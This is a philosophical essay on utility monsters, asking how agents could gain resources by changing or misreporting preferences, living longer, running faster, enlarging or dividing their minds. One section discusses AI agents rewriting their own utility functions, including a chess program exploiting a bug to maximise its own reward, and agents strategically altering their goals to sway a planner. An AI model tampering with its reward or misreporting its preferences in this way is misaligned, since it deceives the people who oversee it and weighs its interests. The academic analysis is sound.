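B has lost interest in its second choice, but it doesn't want Z any more than before, at least compared with W. If A does the same, so that each agent cares only about its own favourite, X and Z tie at 1 and the planner has to toss a coin. On the original scales, the coin toss is worth 0.6 to A and 0.5 to B, while the compromise was worth 0.6 and 0.8, so A is no better off than before they changed their preferences and B is worse off.

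But the zero-one rule limits the damage. B can never put more than one point between two options, however fanatical it becomes, so two agents who want the opposite just as strongly will outvote it. Equal variance offers less protection. Suppose there are a hundred options. An agent that cares only about getting one particular option, and is indifferent among the rest, puts about ten standard deviations between that option and the others. An agent that divides the options into fifty good and fifty bad puts only two between the groups. The single-minded agent therefore has five times as much influence over whether its one option beats another, which gives agents a reason to become single-minded about whatever is currently at stake.

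Agents can lie about their preferences instead of changing them. *It's Not All Black and White* (2025) considers a rule that gives each good to whoever reports the highest normalised value for it. A participant can sometimes gain by claiming to value only one good, with no risk of ending up worse off. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a post about joint work with MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord, notes that every normalisation can be manipulated by lying unless it lets one party dictate the result or sometimes picks an option that is worse for everyone.

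The result may be tolerable even if everyone lies, though. Sobel's *Manipulation of Preferences and Relative Utilitarianism* studies a game in which people divide goods by the relative utilitarian rule and each chooses what utility function to report. Every division that a constrained market would produce if everyone had the same income is a stable outcome of this game, meaning that nobody gains by changing their report alone. Under some conditions, these divisions are the only stable outcomes. They are close to the result of Dworkin's auction.

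### Whether everyone should have an equal say

Shulman and Bostrom agree that equal-say approaches mostly rule out super-beneficiaries whose advantage is the strength of their preferences, but they think these approaches leave out too much. For example, a digital thermostat might get the same weight as a psychologically complex mind, because its preference about the temperature also runs from 0 to 1.

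One could reply that a planner should decide which things have preferences that matter before normalising anything. Oesterheld (2018), in *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, offers a starting point. The method weights each goal a physical structure might have by how likely someone with that goal would have been to make exactly that structure. A rock fits no particular goal, so it doesn't count. But a thermostat fits a goal quite well, and the method favours simple goals, so the thermostat would probably still count to some extent. The planner needs a view about moral status to exclude it, and facts about preferences alone do not supply one.

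Shulman and Bostrom also object that equal say ignores how strong desires feel. We judge the strength of our own and other people's desires partly by the emotions that go with them, and normalisation discards that evidence. *Weighted Utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the Market* restores some of it by returning to Edgeworth's unit, the smallest difference a person can notice. More sensitive people get more weight, which the paper describes as "one person one vote" adjusted for need. But an agent might acquire this sensitivity. If A can distinguish 40 steps between its worst and best options and B can distinguish 100, B has two and a half times A's weight and gets Z. So B could gain by training itself to notice finer differences. If a measure responds to real strength, an agent will gain weight by really becoming stronger in that respect, and a total utilitarian may think it should.

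Their remaining objection concerns bargaining power. Suppose B could walk away and get 0.9 on its own scale, while A would be left with nothing. The compromise chosen under equal say is worth only 0.8 to B, so B would leave. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that a contractarian, who bases morality on what people would agree to, could set the weights by imagining how the parties would bargain. A contractarian might then choose Z, since both agents prefer it to having no deal. A super-beneficiary could dominate this arrangement only as far as its bargaining power allowed. But Shulman and Bostrom admit that the approach comes dangerously close to "might makes right", and that it gives no guidance to people who want to help the vulnerable regardless of what the vulnerable can offer in return. It also creates a different incentive, because B can now gain by improving what it would get without a deal.

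### Whether an agent would want to change

It may seem odd for an agent to change its preferences in order to satisfy them. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues that agents normally have a reason to keep their final goals, since they are more likely to achieve those goals if they still have them later. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) prove a version of this for idealised agents that can rewrite themselves at will.

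Everitt and colleagues show that whether an agent has reason to change its own preferences depends on how it evaluates the future. In their model, a utility function gives each moment a number from 0 to 1, and later moments count for less. A hedonistic agent, in their terms, judges each future moment by the utility function it will have then, so its best plan is to give itself one that assigns 1 to everything. Their example is a chess program that finds a bug allowing it to do this, after which it has no reason to try to win.

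A realistic agent, by contrast, predicts how its altered self would behave and judges the results by its present goals. If the chess program did this, it would foresee that its altered self would play badly, so it would leave its goals alone. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, had already reached a similar result for agents that modify themselves only when they strictly gain by it. Everitt and colleagues proved that even without this restriction, a realistic agent that starts out choosing optimally will make only harmless changes. An agent that uses its present goals but fails to foresee how a change would affect its behaviour may still damage itself by accident.

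If B is hedonistic and the planner uses the zero-one rule, B makes itself perfectly content with all four options. It then has no preferences to add to the sum, so the planner chooses X, A's favourite, and B is fully satisfied with it. B's change leaves everyone else with more, which is almost the opposite of what a utility monster does.

The worrying case is a realistic B, which prefers Z to Y by its present goals and can see that devaluing Y will get it Z. B's incentive to devalue Y does not contradict the theorem, because Everitt and colleagues assume that what an agent receives from the world cannot depend on how it has modified itself. They describe this as mainly a technical assumption, but it fails when a planner reads B's preferences and acts on them, and B then has a reason, by its present goals, to change those goals.

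Miller and colleagues identify three conditions that are likely to hold in most cases where an AI system would want to change its utility function. The system expects the change to serve its old goals, it cares how other agents treat it, and those agents can at least partly observe its goals. B meets all three conditions, but an agent powerful enough to ignore everyone else would not, so B's incentive comes from the planner's policy of responding to preferences.

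B's new preferences also affect its later choices. Suppose it later has to choose between Y for certain and a 20 per cent chance of Z, with W otherwise. B now takes the gamble, because it values the gamble at 0.2 and Y at only 0.1. By its old preferences, this choice loses 0.6. The change gained B only 0.2, so it is worthwhile only if the probability of facing such a choice is below one third. B would avoid this loss if it could undo the change after the planner's decision, or if it could lie convincingly about its preferences instead of changing them.

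Some philosophers doubt that rationality gives agents even a default reason to keep their goals. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, argue that an agent that abandons a goal never fails to pursue a goal it has at the time. A critic on LessWrong replies with the case of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue and knows she will lose this goal unless she presses a button. The critic says that if she doesn't press it, she is irrational at that moment, because she still has the goal and is giving up a necessary means to it. The critic seems right about agents that care about the future when they choose. But B could change its preferences on either view, since it would do so to get what it wants now.

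A planner could remove the incentive by acting on the preferences that agents had before they knew how it would use those preferences. B would then gain nothing by devaluing the compromise. But the planner would also ignore people who changed their minds for good reasons, such as Arneson's religious convert, and keep giving them what they no longer want.

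## Minds made longer-lived, faster or larger

Lifespan, processing speed and brain size are easier to measure than the strength of a preference. A person who enlarged their mind in one of these ways could probably prove it, but would find it harder to prove that the change had increased their welfare.

### A longer life

Suppose Cleo, back at *k* = 1, takes a treatment that lets her live nine times as long as her 99 neighbours. She has to spread her share over nine normal lifespans, so each gets a ninth of it. On the square-root schedule, a share of *x* then gives her welfare of 9√(*x*/9), or 3√*x*. She would have the same welfare if she had raised her *k* to 3, so a total utilitarian again gives her 8.33 units.

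Ponthiere (2024), in *Are long-lived persons utility monsters?*, proves that this kind of result does not depend on the square root. Let *U*(*x*) be the welfare that one normal lifespan yields from *x* units, with diminishing returns. Someone who lives *L* lifespans and spreads *x* units evenly over them gets *L* × *U*(*x*/*L*). An extra unit does this person more good than it would do someone with a normal lifespan and the same share, because each of the long-lived person's lifespans has less to start with. Total welfare is greatest when every lifespan gets the same amount, so a person who lives *L* times as long gets *L* times an ordinary share.

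Parfit assumed that a utility monster must have a life millions of times better than ours. Ponthiere rejects this because only marginal welfare affects the division. He therefore defines an *S*-utility monster as a person whose presence would lead a total utilitarian to give each ordinary person at most a fraction *S* of an equal share. How small *S* must be to make the division unacceptable is a moral judgement.

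If we duplicated such a monster, neither copy would meet the definition, since neither would benefit more than the other. Ponthiere therefore also defines a collective utility monster, a group of any size whose members together leave each outsider at most a fraction *S* of an equal share. A group of *M* long-lived people among *N* ordinary ones qualifies when *L* is at least 1/*S* + (1/*S* − 1)*N*/*M*. The table applies this condition to a hundred people and a hundred units, with *S* = 1/10.

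| Long-lived people | Lifespans each must live | Units for each of them | Units for everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 901 | 90.1 | 0.1 |
| 50 | 19 | 1.9 | 0.1 |
| 90 | 11 | 1.1 | 0.1 |

If a normal life lasts 80 years, one person would need to live about 72,000 years to take almost everything. Methuselah, who lived to 969 in the Bible, would still leave each of his 99 neighbours with nine tenths of a unit. But a large group can take almost everything even if each member gets less than two ordinary shares.

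Ponthiere applies the condition to Australia, where the half of the population that dies later lives about 40 per cent longer on average than the half that dies earlier. A total utilitarian would leave each short-lived Australian with about 83 per cent of an equal share. Few people would call that monstrous, and Ponthiere suggests that a plausible *S* might be as low as 10 per cent. He adds that Nozick would object to a transfer of any size, because Nozick rejected the reason for it.

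Even in the extreme cases, nobody lives in luxury while others go without. The fifty people who live 19 lifespans spend a tenth of a unit on each lifespan, as their neighbours do. Everyone is poor because the same stock of resources has to support ten times as many years of life. This is closer to Parfit's huge population of barely worthwhile lives than to Nozick's monster. The short-lived still have a complaint, because over their whole lives they are worse off than the people who receive their resources, and they lose nine tenths of what an equal division would have given them.

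Ponthiere also cites a puzzle about a single life, which the economist Tyler Cowen called the Methuselah paradox in 1989. However wonderful a life of 200 years is, a long enough life of barely pleasant years contains more welfare. If each of the 200 years is worth 100 points and each barely pleasant year is worth 0.01, the longer life has the higher total after two million years. Anyone who would still choose the 200 years has to deny that welfare adds up over a life in this way, perhaps by limiting how much one life can contain.

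The paradox matters to Cleo because her claim to nine shares assumes that each later lifespan is as good for her as the first. If Chappell is right that the projects which matter most fit into a normal lifespan, her later centuries add less, and so does each unit she uses in them. She would need evidence that other treated people lived that long and were still enjoying themselves near the end. A cautious distributor could give her the shares in instalments, so that she received nothing for years she did not live.

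A longer life, like Cleo's unpleasant training, can lower total welfare while benefiting the person who lives it. Suppose everyone loses half a point of welfare per lifespan to illness and tedium. Before Cleo's treatment, each of the hundred people has half a point and the total is 50. Afterwards she has 4.16 points, but the others lose 3.74 between them and the total falls to 49.92. Ponthiere treats lifespans as given, so he does not consider people who lengthen their lives to receive more.

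### A faster mind

A faster mind could also experience more in the same amount of time. In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom and Yudkowsky (2014) describe an upload, a hypothetical computer version of a human brain, that runs a thousand times faster than the original. It would experience about 17 minutes in each second of clock time and a thousand years in each calendar year.

This is different from misjudging the time. A stimulant can make a person's thoughts race and an hour seem long, but the brain's basic operations probably still run at about their usual speed, whereas everything in the upload runs faster.

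Suppose the upload commits a crime and a court sentences it to four years in prison. The upload serves 4,000 subjective years if the court goes by the calendar, but is free in a day and a half if the court goes by subjective time. Bostrom and Yudkowsky propose that whenever the duration of an experience matters in itself, "it is the experience’s subjective duration that counts", although they say they are not arguing for this principle. Bostrom's *Desire, time and ethical weight* (2006) applies the same measure to desires, giving more weight to those that last longer in subjective time.

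Speed affects the division of resources because a digital mind could use extra resources to run faster. Shulman and Bostrom expect that doubling such a mind's speed would take roughly twice as much hardware, until it came close to the limits of the technology. The welfare it gained from each extra unit of resources would therefore be nearly constant, while a human's gain diminishes. Suppose Cleo is a digital mind that gains one point of welfare from every unit, and her 99 neighbours are still on the square-root schedule. With one unit each, they all have one point. But a total utilitarian would keep moving resources to Cleo until each neighbour had a quarter of a unit and she had 75.25. She becomes close to a utility monster even though she gets no more from her first unit than her neighbours do.

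#### What a longer feeling consists of

All this assumes that a subjective year contains as much welfare as an ordinary one, however little clock time it takes. In *Welfare and Felt Duration*, Mogensen (2025) focuses on pain and argues that we have no good reason to believe this. He grants that time can feel slower or faster, but thinks that this feeling no longer seems to matter for welfare once we ask what it consists of.

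Believing that a pain lasted longer does not make it worse, so felt duration must be something other than a belief about how long the pain lasted. One theory starts from people's reports of life-threatening accidents. A student whose steering failed at 60 miles an hour said that the car seemed to take five minutes to stop. The philosophers Valtteri Arstila and Ian Phillips suggest that thoughts speed up in an emergency, which makes outside events seem slow by comparison. Mogensen finds this plausible but doubts that a pain is worse just because the person thinks faster while feeling it. Racing thoughts might make the pain more intense, but then it would be worse because of its intensity rather than its felt duration.

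Another theory holds that experience comes in separate frames, like a film, and that an event feels longer if it takes up more of them. Animals may differ in how fast their frames follow each other. Humans see a light as steady once it flickers about 60 times a second, but the pied flycatcher, a small bird, can still see flicker at more than twice that rate. However, a mind with continuous experience also seems possible. It would have no frames, yet eight hours of pain would surely be worse for it than one second of pain.

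Extra frames would matter if each one were a brief burst of consciousness followed by an unconscious gap, because packing the bursts closer together would fill more of the day with pain. But if each burst lasts *x* milliseconds and each gap *y*, closing the gaps makes the pain at most 1 + *y*/*x* times as bad, which is only twice as bad if bursts and gaps are equally long. The pain could become a thousand times as bad only if ordinary people were unconscious for 99.9 per cent of their waking lives. Any increase would come from the pain filling more clock time, so this explanation does not support counting subjective time.

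Jason Schukraft, who studied the question in animals, offers an analogy in favour of subjective time. The badness of an electric shock depends on how intense it feels, not on how strong the current is, so perhaps the badness of a pain depends on how long it feels. Mogensen replies in his blog post *Why I’m skeptical about using subjective time experience to assign moral weights* that, when you touch a hot stove, the counterpart of the stove's temperature is how long your hand stays on it. The burning sensation matters in itself, unlike the temperature or the contact time, and we can measure how long the sensation lasts with a clock.

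#### The same life at different speeds

Many people believe in subjective time because of a thought experiment that Mogensen also discusses. Tiny probes record everything that happens in Simone's nervous system from birth to death. Computers later replay the recording at various speeds, and each replay creates a conscious person with all of Simone's experiences. One replay takes decades and another takes less than an hour, but the people living these lives cannot tell the difference. It seems natural to conclude all these lives contain the same amount of pleasure and pain.

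Mogensen replies with the example of a mind that has almost no memory and feels an unchanging pain, which lasts one second in one case and two seconds in another. We can match every moment of the shorter pain with a moment twice as far into the longer one, and the mind could not tell the matched moments apart. Yet the two-second pain is worse, so experiences can be indistinguishable in this sense without being equally bad.

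This refutes the general principle, but it does not settle Simone's case. Nothing happens during the unchanging pain, so we could measure how much of it there is only by the clock. Simone, by contrast, falls in love and loses her parents, and each replay contains all of these events exactly once. A defender of subjective time can say that the amount of experience depends on how much happens in the mind. Mogensen objects to a similar argument, which infers that the lives contain equal welfare because the computations are identical. Abstract models of computation leave out how long each step takes, and he thinks this shows that they are incomplete models of the mind, not that time is irrelevant.

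A reader of the blog post pointed out that slowing a processor's clock normally lengthens the pauses between steps, not the steps themselves. If the simulated person feels nothing during the pauses, the slow replay contains no more pain than the fast one, even when measured in objective time. I think this is the best argument for the fast mind. It would make speed matter without assuming that felt duration matters, but it depends on when a computer would be conscious, which nobody knows.

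Someone who thinks that knowledge or achievement is good in itself has a simpler reason to side with the upload. If it learns in a year what a human would need a thousand years to learn, it has learned just as much. Mogensen's argument is about feelings, so it has less force when applied to knowledge or achievement.

The upload could prove its speed by solving problems against a clock, but that would not show that its pleasures count a thousand times as much. Schukraft was 70 per cent confident that animals differ in their rate of experience in a way that matters morally, while Mogensen suggests 10 to 30 per cent. Even at the lowest of these figures, a total utilitarian who goes by expected welfare would give the upload a great deal. If there is a 10 per cent chance that its calendar year is worth a thousand human years, and otherwise it is worth one, the expected value is about 101 human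 years.

### A larger mind

A larger brain might have more experience at every moment. Trammell (2024) argues that even if two pleasures are equally intense, one can be bigger and therefore better, much as one visual field can be wider than another. For example, someone lying in a warm bath feels warmth over more of their body than someone only soaking their feet, though perhaps no more intensely.

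Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, asks when extra hardware produces extra experience. He first argues that two complete brains in identical states have two experiences rather than sharing one. If they shared one, there would be nothing wrong with copying a brain in agony. In an infinite universe, it would also follow that nobody could ever cause any new pain, because every possible state of a human brain would almost certainly exist somewhere already.

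He then imagines a conscious computer made of copper wire. If someone slid a sheet of insulation lengthwise through every part of it, the two halves would become separate computers, each able to keep running even if the other received different inputs. There would then be two streams of experience, even if the halves never moved apart.

Suppose someone duplicates only a machine's individual logic gates, and the signals from each gate and its copy merge before they reach the next gate. The machine then has twice as many gates but no more experience, because a single gate is too simple to be conscious and no larger part runs separately from its copy. If longer stretches of circuit run separately before their signals merge, those stretches eventually become complex enough to have experiences of their own, and fragments of the original experience occur twice.

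Bostrom thinks there can even be a fraction of an experience. A computer with unreliable parts might, by luck, go through exactly the same steps as a reliable one. It would be arbitrary to pick one level of reliability at which its experience suddenly appeared, so he suggests that the quantity of experience rises gradually with reliability, and might for example be 0.85. Whoever had the experience would notice no difference. If it were painful, there would be less pain only in the sense that there is less when one person has a headache than when two people do.

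This is a problem for anyone who claims a larger share because their mind contains more experience of the same kind. They cannot feel the increase, so their testimony is no evidence of it. They would have to show that parts of their brain could work independently and that those parts were complex enough to be conscious. Thicker nerves or a spare for every neuron would not be enough. If the whole brain ran twice, they would have copied themselves and might count as two people.

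Adam Shriver, in a review for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, finds little support for the idea that capacity for welfare rises in proportion to the number of neurons. If it did, a human, with about 86 billion neurons, would have 390 times the capacity of a chicken, with about 220 million. In one study, people with a thicker cortex in one region were more sensitive to pain, but other studies link greater pain to a smaller volume in areas associated with pain. In brain scans, the pattern of activity seems to matter, not the number of active neurons. Intelligence may even make some suffering easier to bear, because an intelligent creature can tell itself that the pain will soon end. Shriver would keep neuron counts as one indicator among several.

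These studies are about the intensity of experience, so they do not refute Trammell, who compares experiences of equal intensity. But they leave someone with an enlarged brain no accepted measure to cite. That person would do better to show that the new tissue lets them feel something new, such as sensations from an extra pair of arms, because they could describe that difference.

### A few giants or many tiny minds

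Even if larger minds have more welfare, they cost more to build and run. Shulman and Bostrom point out that the best size for a mind depends on whether welfare grows faster or more slowly than cost. Suppose we have 100 units to spend on creating minds, and a mind that costs *c* units has *c* to the power *a* points of welfare. The table shows the total welfare for minds of three sizes.

| How welfare grows with cost | One mind costing 100 units | 100 minds costing 1 unit each | 10,000 minds costing 0.01 units each |
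|---|---|---|---|
| faster (*a* = 2) | 10,000 | 100 | 1 |
| at the same rate (*a* = 1) | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| more slowly (*a* = ½) | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |

If doubling a mind's resources more than doubles its welfare, it is always better to build one larger mind than two smaller ones with the same total resources. If doubling them less than doubles its welfare, it is better to split them. Splitting has a limit, because a creature probably needs some minimum number of neurons to feel pain at all.

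Human-sized minds would be best only if the pattern changed near our own size, a coincidence Shulman and Bostrom find a little suspicious. Even if our brains were the ideal size, they would not be ideally built for welfare. For example, much of the human cortex processes fine visual detail, yet blind people seem just as aware as anyone else.

If moral weight rises more slowly than neuron count, large groups of tiny existing animals can outweigh a person. The Effective Altruism Forum post *small animals have enormous brains for their size* estimates that a human body carries 1.5 to 2.5 million mites. If each mite has only 302 neurons, the number in a tiny roundworm, and moral weight rises with the square root of neuron count, 1.5 million mites together have about 89 times the moral weight of their host, despite having less than one per cent as many neurons.

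Total utilitarians who accept slow growth therefore have a reason to create many tiny minds, but average utilitarians do not, since each tiny mind has very little welfare. If the number of minds is fixed, slow growth favours giving equal resources to minds of the same kind. Cleo would have no claim to extra resources for enlarging her brain, because her neighbours could gain more by using those resources for smaller enlargements of their own.

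If a mind's welfare grows faster than the resources used to enlarge it, a total utilitarian would put all the resources into one giant mind. At the start, Cleo and her neighbours have equally good claims to be that mind. But if nobody can turn brain tissue back into resources, a total utilitarian would give the rest of the stock to whoever enlarges first, even slightly, because each further unit does more good in the mind that is already largest.

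## A person who divides into many

Cleo could also enlarge her claim by becoming more people. Suppose she divides into a hundred people, each with an ordinary *k* of 1, while her 99 neighbours stay as they are. A total utilitarian would now divide the 100 units equally among 199 people, giving each about half a unit. The hundred Cleos would have 50.25 units between them, the same amount a single Cleo would get by raising her *k* to 10. But each would have only 0.71 points of welfare, whereas the original Cleo had 1. Dividing therefore benefits Cleo only if she cares about what her successors have in total, or if one of them can end up with everything they collect.

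Philosophers call this kind of division "fission". In the usual example, surgeons transplant each half of a patient's brain into a different body, and the two people who wake up both remember the patient's life.

### Two people in one body

Philosophers disagree about what happens to the patient. If the surgeons had transplanted one half of the brain and destroyed the other, many would say that the patient had survived. When they transplant both halves, the two people who wake up have equally good claims to be the patient, but they cannot both be the patient, because they would then be the same person. A common answer is that the patient ceases to exist and two new people take the patient's place. Noonan (2023), in *Fission, Self-Interest and Commonsense Ethics*, objects that this makes the patient's survival in one body depend on whether somebody destroys the other half of the brain.

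Multiple occupancy avoids this result by holding that there were two people all along, who shared one body until the operation separated them. The philosopher David Lewis defended this view in 1976. He thought of a person as a series of person-stages connected by memory, personality and whatever else matters in survival. Each stage is the person at a particular time. Two people can have the same early stages, as two bus routes can have the same first few stops. On this view fission kills nobody, and a criminal cannot escape punishment by dividing, since both of the people who emerge committed the crime.

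### The cherry pie

Briggs and Nolan use multiple occupancy to construct a new kind of utility monster. Six people plan to share a cherry pie equally, one slice each. The first slice a person eats gives them 32 points of welfare, and each further slice gives half as much as the one before, so all six would give one person 63. The equal split therefore produces the greatest total. Then one of the six announces that they are scheduled to divide into a hundred people next week. If multiple occupancy is true, a hundred people already share that person's body, and each of them enjoys every slice it eats.

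If the other five give up their slices, they lose 160 points. A single eater would gain only 31 points from the rest of the pie, but a hundred people would gain 3,100.

| Division of the pie | Each of the five | Each of the hundred | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one slice per body | 32 | 32 | 3,360 | 32 |
| everything to the hundred | 0 | 63 | 6,300 | 60 |

Briggs and Nolan give the averages as 16 and 29.52, which do not match their other figures. Everyone has 32 points when each body gets one slice, and 29.52 is the gain of 3,100 divided by 105 people. Correcting the averages does not change the verdict that average utilitarians also give away the whole pie.

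Someone who will divide into fewer people should get fewer extra slices. Someone who will become three people should get a second slice, because it is worth 48 points in that body and only 32 in any other. If the person will become 33 or more people, even the sixth slice does more good in that person's body, so the other five people get nothing.

This eater enjoys pie no more than anyone else does. Chappell's distinctive complaint about Nozick's monster was that one individual should not outweigh everybody else. That complaint does not apply here, because a hundred people outweigh five. Yet the division looks unfair. The hundred will have digested the pie before they separate, so their claim does not rest on anything they will need afterwards.

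The eater could also book the appointment, finish the pie and then cancel. In that case there was only ever one person in the chair, and total welfare is 63 points instead of 192. A total utilitarian who goes by expected welfare would rather give the eater the whole pie than split it evenly, even if the chance of the eater keeping the appointment were only 5 per cent.

On one version of multiple occupancy, two people can share a body even if no surgery ever takes place. David Braddon-Mitchell and Caroline West hold that what counts as survival depends partly on people's own attitudes and customs. In their example, someone who has always regarded teletransportation as death comes to see it as a way to travel, and then steps into the machine to go to the beach. They conclude that two people shared that body, one of whom dies while the other arrives at the beach. If they are right, people could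 double their claim to pie by changing their view of teletransportation and then using the machine.

### Dividing when it makes everyone worse off

Briggs and Nolan also ask whether a total utilitarian should cause fission. A patient near the end of a happy life has a week to live, and the hospital has a machine that divides a person in two but leaves both in chronic pain. Each of them has a life slightly more than half as good as the patient's would have been. Suppose the undivided life would have been worth 100 points and each pass through the machine leaves people with 51 per cent of the value they would otherwise have had. One pass produces two lives worth 51 points each, for a total of 102. Ten passes produce 1,024 lives worth about 0.12 points each, for a total of about 122.

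A total utilitarian has to keep using the machine. Briggs and Nolan think this may be worse than Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion. In Parfit's case, the people with barely worthwhile lives would not otherwise have existed, so they have arguably gained something. Here, each resulting person would have been better off as the one undivided patient.

An average utilitarian would leave the machine off, but has trouble with another of Lewis's examples. Lewis imagined that Methuselah's memories and character change completely every 137 years. If all the stages of one person must be connected to one another, each 137-year stretch of his life is a different person, and infinitely many of these people attend his 300th birthday party. The welfare of two ordinary guests, Bill and Ted, makes no difference to an average taken over infinitely many people, so an average utilitarian would let them suffer for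 years in a mine to bring Methuselah a diamond he slightly enjoys. Total utilitarians cannot even explain why they should bring him a free cake, since total welfare is infinite with or without it.

We could avoid this by saying that a chain of connections is enough to make Methuselah one person throughout his life. But someone who divided after one minute, again half a minute later, and so on, would still become infinitely many people within two minutes.

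### Ways out of the pie case

Briggs and Nolan count the pleasure once for each of the hundred people who share it. One objection is that this counts a single pleasure a hundred times. Lewis himself counted people who share a stage as one person at that time, which explains why we say that six people are at the table. Briggs and Nolan do not think utilitarians can count this way, because utilitarians want to make the world better as a whole, not just at one moment.

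A more promising change is to add up the welfare of person-stages rather than persons. The eater has only one stage at the table, so each body gets one slice. But the shape of a life then seems to stop mattering. The philosopher David Velleman compares a life that rises from a destitute childhood to a contented old age with one that declines from a contented childhood to a destitute old age. Many people think the rising life is better, although both contain equally good stages. A utilitarian who counts stages has to either deny this or say that how well a stage goes depends partly on what comes later.

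In *Should the Number of Overlapping Experiencers Count?* (2023), Javier-Castellanos argues that appealing to a shared experience does not save multiple occupancy. Manuel and Jimena have equally painful migraines, and you have one painkiller. Manuel is going to divide and Jimena is not, but this seems to give you no reason to prefer him. A defender of multiple occupancy can say that the two people already in Manuel's body share one pain. But a pain matters because it is bad for whoever feels it, and if two people feel this one, it is hard to see why only one of them should count. If twins with linked brains shared a headache but had otherwise separate minds, curing it would seem to help two people. One could answer that Manuel's two occupants share everything, not just a headache, but then it is tempting to say there is only one person. Javier-Castellanos would say so, and prefers a theory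 on which persons are themselves stages.

The occupants may not even share all their mental states. *The Problem of Too Many Mental Tokens Reconsidered*, by Kovacs, describes Tom, who keeps calm during fission by thinking that grass is green. Both people who emerge are still thinking it, without interruption. Kovacs argues that a thought, unlike a person or a pain, does not have earlier and later parts that two thoughts could share, and concludes that there were probably two thoughts from the start. If so, counting a shared experience once might work for the taste of pie but not for welfare that consists in thoughts, such as being satisfied with one's life.

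Someone who rejects multiple occupancy altogether can say that the eater is one person and that a hundred new people will replace them. This restores the even split, but also Noonan's objection about the other half of the brain. Parfit accepted that consequence because he thought identity is not what matters in survival. Other philosophers allow one person to be identical to several later people, but then it is unclear how many people a utilitarian should count.

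Changing how we combine people's welfare helps less than one might hope. Prioritarians who use square-root weighting still give everything to the hundred. Under logarithmic priority, raising Cleo's *k* did not change her share, but the number of people she divides into does. If she is going to divide into a hundred after the resources have been used, she gets 50.25 of the 100 units. Maximin protects her neighbours, because it ignores how many people are at each level of welfare.

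Person-affecting views do not help either. They treat the welfare of people we would have to create differently from that of other people, but multiple occupancy implies that the hundred pie-eaters already exist. Thornley argues in *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views* that fission creates a wider dilemma for these views. They either face fission versions of the problems that make people reject total utilitarianism, or abandon the spirit of their founding idea, that an outcome can be better only if it is better for someone.

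Briggs and Nolan think it would be strange for a utilitarian who had accepted Nozick's monster to abandon utilitarianism because of this one. That utilitarian could compare the hundred overlapping people with other groups that the public once refused to recognise as equally important. But the comparison assumes that there really are a hundred people, and the odd result is itself a reason to doubt that.

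### Dividing and merging again

Theories of equal individual rights seem to resist Nozick's monster because they give it one vote and one person's share, however much it enjoys cake. But applying these theories requires counting people, and Schwitzgebel describes a "fission-fusion monster" that can change the number by dividing and merging at will. It might divide into a million people, claim a vote and a welfare payment for each, and then merge into one very well-off individual. Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Full Rights Dilemma*, asks how many votes, stimulus cheques and college places should go to someone who is one person on Monday, becomes a thousand, and is one person again on Wednesday.

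Equal shares protected Cleo's neighbours when she tripled her *k*, since she still got only one unit, but not if she divides into a hundred just before the distribution. Her copies then receive 50.25 units together, and they can outvote the 99 neighbours. If they merge before using any of the units, the reunited Cleo has 7.09 points of welfare and each neighbour has 0.71. Total welfare falls from 100 to about 77.

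A total utilitarian who foresaw the merger would have given Cleo one unit, because only one person would use it. Here maximizing the sum protects the neighbours better than equal shares do. But a utilitarian who counts persons and accepts multiple occupancy cannot use this defence. Lewis thought that people who merge go on existing in the same body, so the reunited Cleo would still count as a hundred people.

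Defenders of equal rights cannot simply refuse to count the copies. In *New in Draft*, a 2026 blog post, Schwitzgebel imagines an artificial person called Shriya who loves science and hates housework. If she made a duplicate to do her housework, the duplicate would hate it just as much, and it would be wrong to stop the duplicate from leaving. But if the duplicate has the same rights as Shriya, she should presumably be able to vote. A billionaire could then create a million voters before an election, or a million residents the day before a census. Waiting periods, shared votes and limits on copying would reduce the abuse, but they would treat some people as less than equal.

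The monster threatens rights in this way when they are rights to a share of something limited, such as political power or public money. A million copies can all have the right not to be tortured without leaving anyone else with less protection. Nozick's property rights are fairly secure too, because dividing gives Cleo's copies no claim to what Ann already owns, and they would have to split Cleo's property among themselves. But a believer in strict property rights who also favours elections still has to decide how many votes the copies get.

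### Whether a duplicate life adds anything

One possible reply to the utility monster is to deny that a million copies matter a million times as much as one person. Kent (2017), in *Replication Ethics*, tests this idea with the case of Alice, a 21-year-old who is about to die. Scientists can scan her brain and simulate the rest of her life on a computer, and Kent stipulates that the simulated life is conscious and worth living. They could run the same life many times, or scan many different people and run each life once. No run affects any other run or the outside world. Kent finds no good reason to care whether the runs happen at the same time or one after another, so the remaining question is whether repetition itself reduces their value.

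On the additive view, if one run has value *V*, a million runs have a value of a million times *V*, whether they are all of Alice or of a million different people. Copying one scan would cost less than making a million, so anyone who holds this view should prefer the million copies of Alice.

Kent uses the term "replication futility" for the opposite view, that running Alice's life again adds nothing once it has happened. One argument for this view is that conscious experience may depend only on how a system processes information, so identical runs might amount to a single experience. Kent adds that even counting the runs is hard, since we could regard each wire in a computer as several thinner wires side by side. Bostrom rejected the idea that identical runs share a single experience, partly because it would imply that copying a brain in agony does no harm.

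On a weaker view, called "replication inferiority", repeated lives are worth less than the same number of different lives. Kent finds it hard to escape the feeling that a universe with a billion Alices is less good than one with a billion different individuals. He might be glad of an extra year of simulated life, but would be little more grateful to hear that the same year would run several times. It also seems unfair to give Alice every life and everybody else none.

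These feelings are weak evidence about what the repeated lives are worth. Kent notes that people tire of oranges but nobody in his example can tire of Alices, because no one meets more than one. His muted gratitude may show only that a repeat adds little for him. Each later Alice still has a life that seems as good from the inside as the first Alice's. The complaint about fairness concerns who gets the lives, and it would make sense even if each repeat had full value.

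Counting extra copies for less looks much worse when the copies need help. Suppose each copy counts for half as much as the one before. A million identical people in agony would then count for less than two people, so we would have to help three people who differ from one another instead. There is also no reason to give one copy full weight and another almost none, since they are exactly alike.

Parfit's views on division concern what it is worth to the person who divides, so they don't support futility in the way they might seem to. In passages that Kent discusses, Parfit says that doubling the years to be lived could be a reason to prefer division to ordinary survival, yet he concludes that division is only about as good as ordinary survival. Cleo might reasonably think that a hundred successors are hardly better for her than one, but the distributor would still have a hundred people to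 feed.

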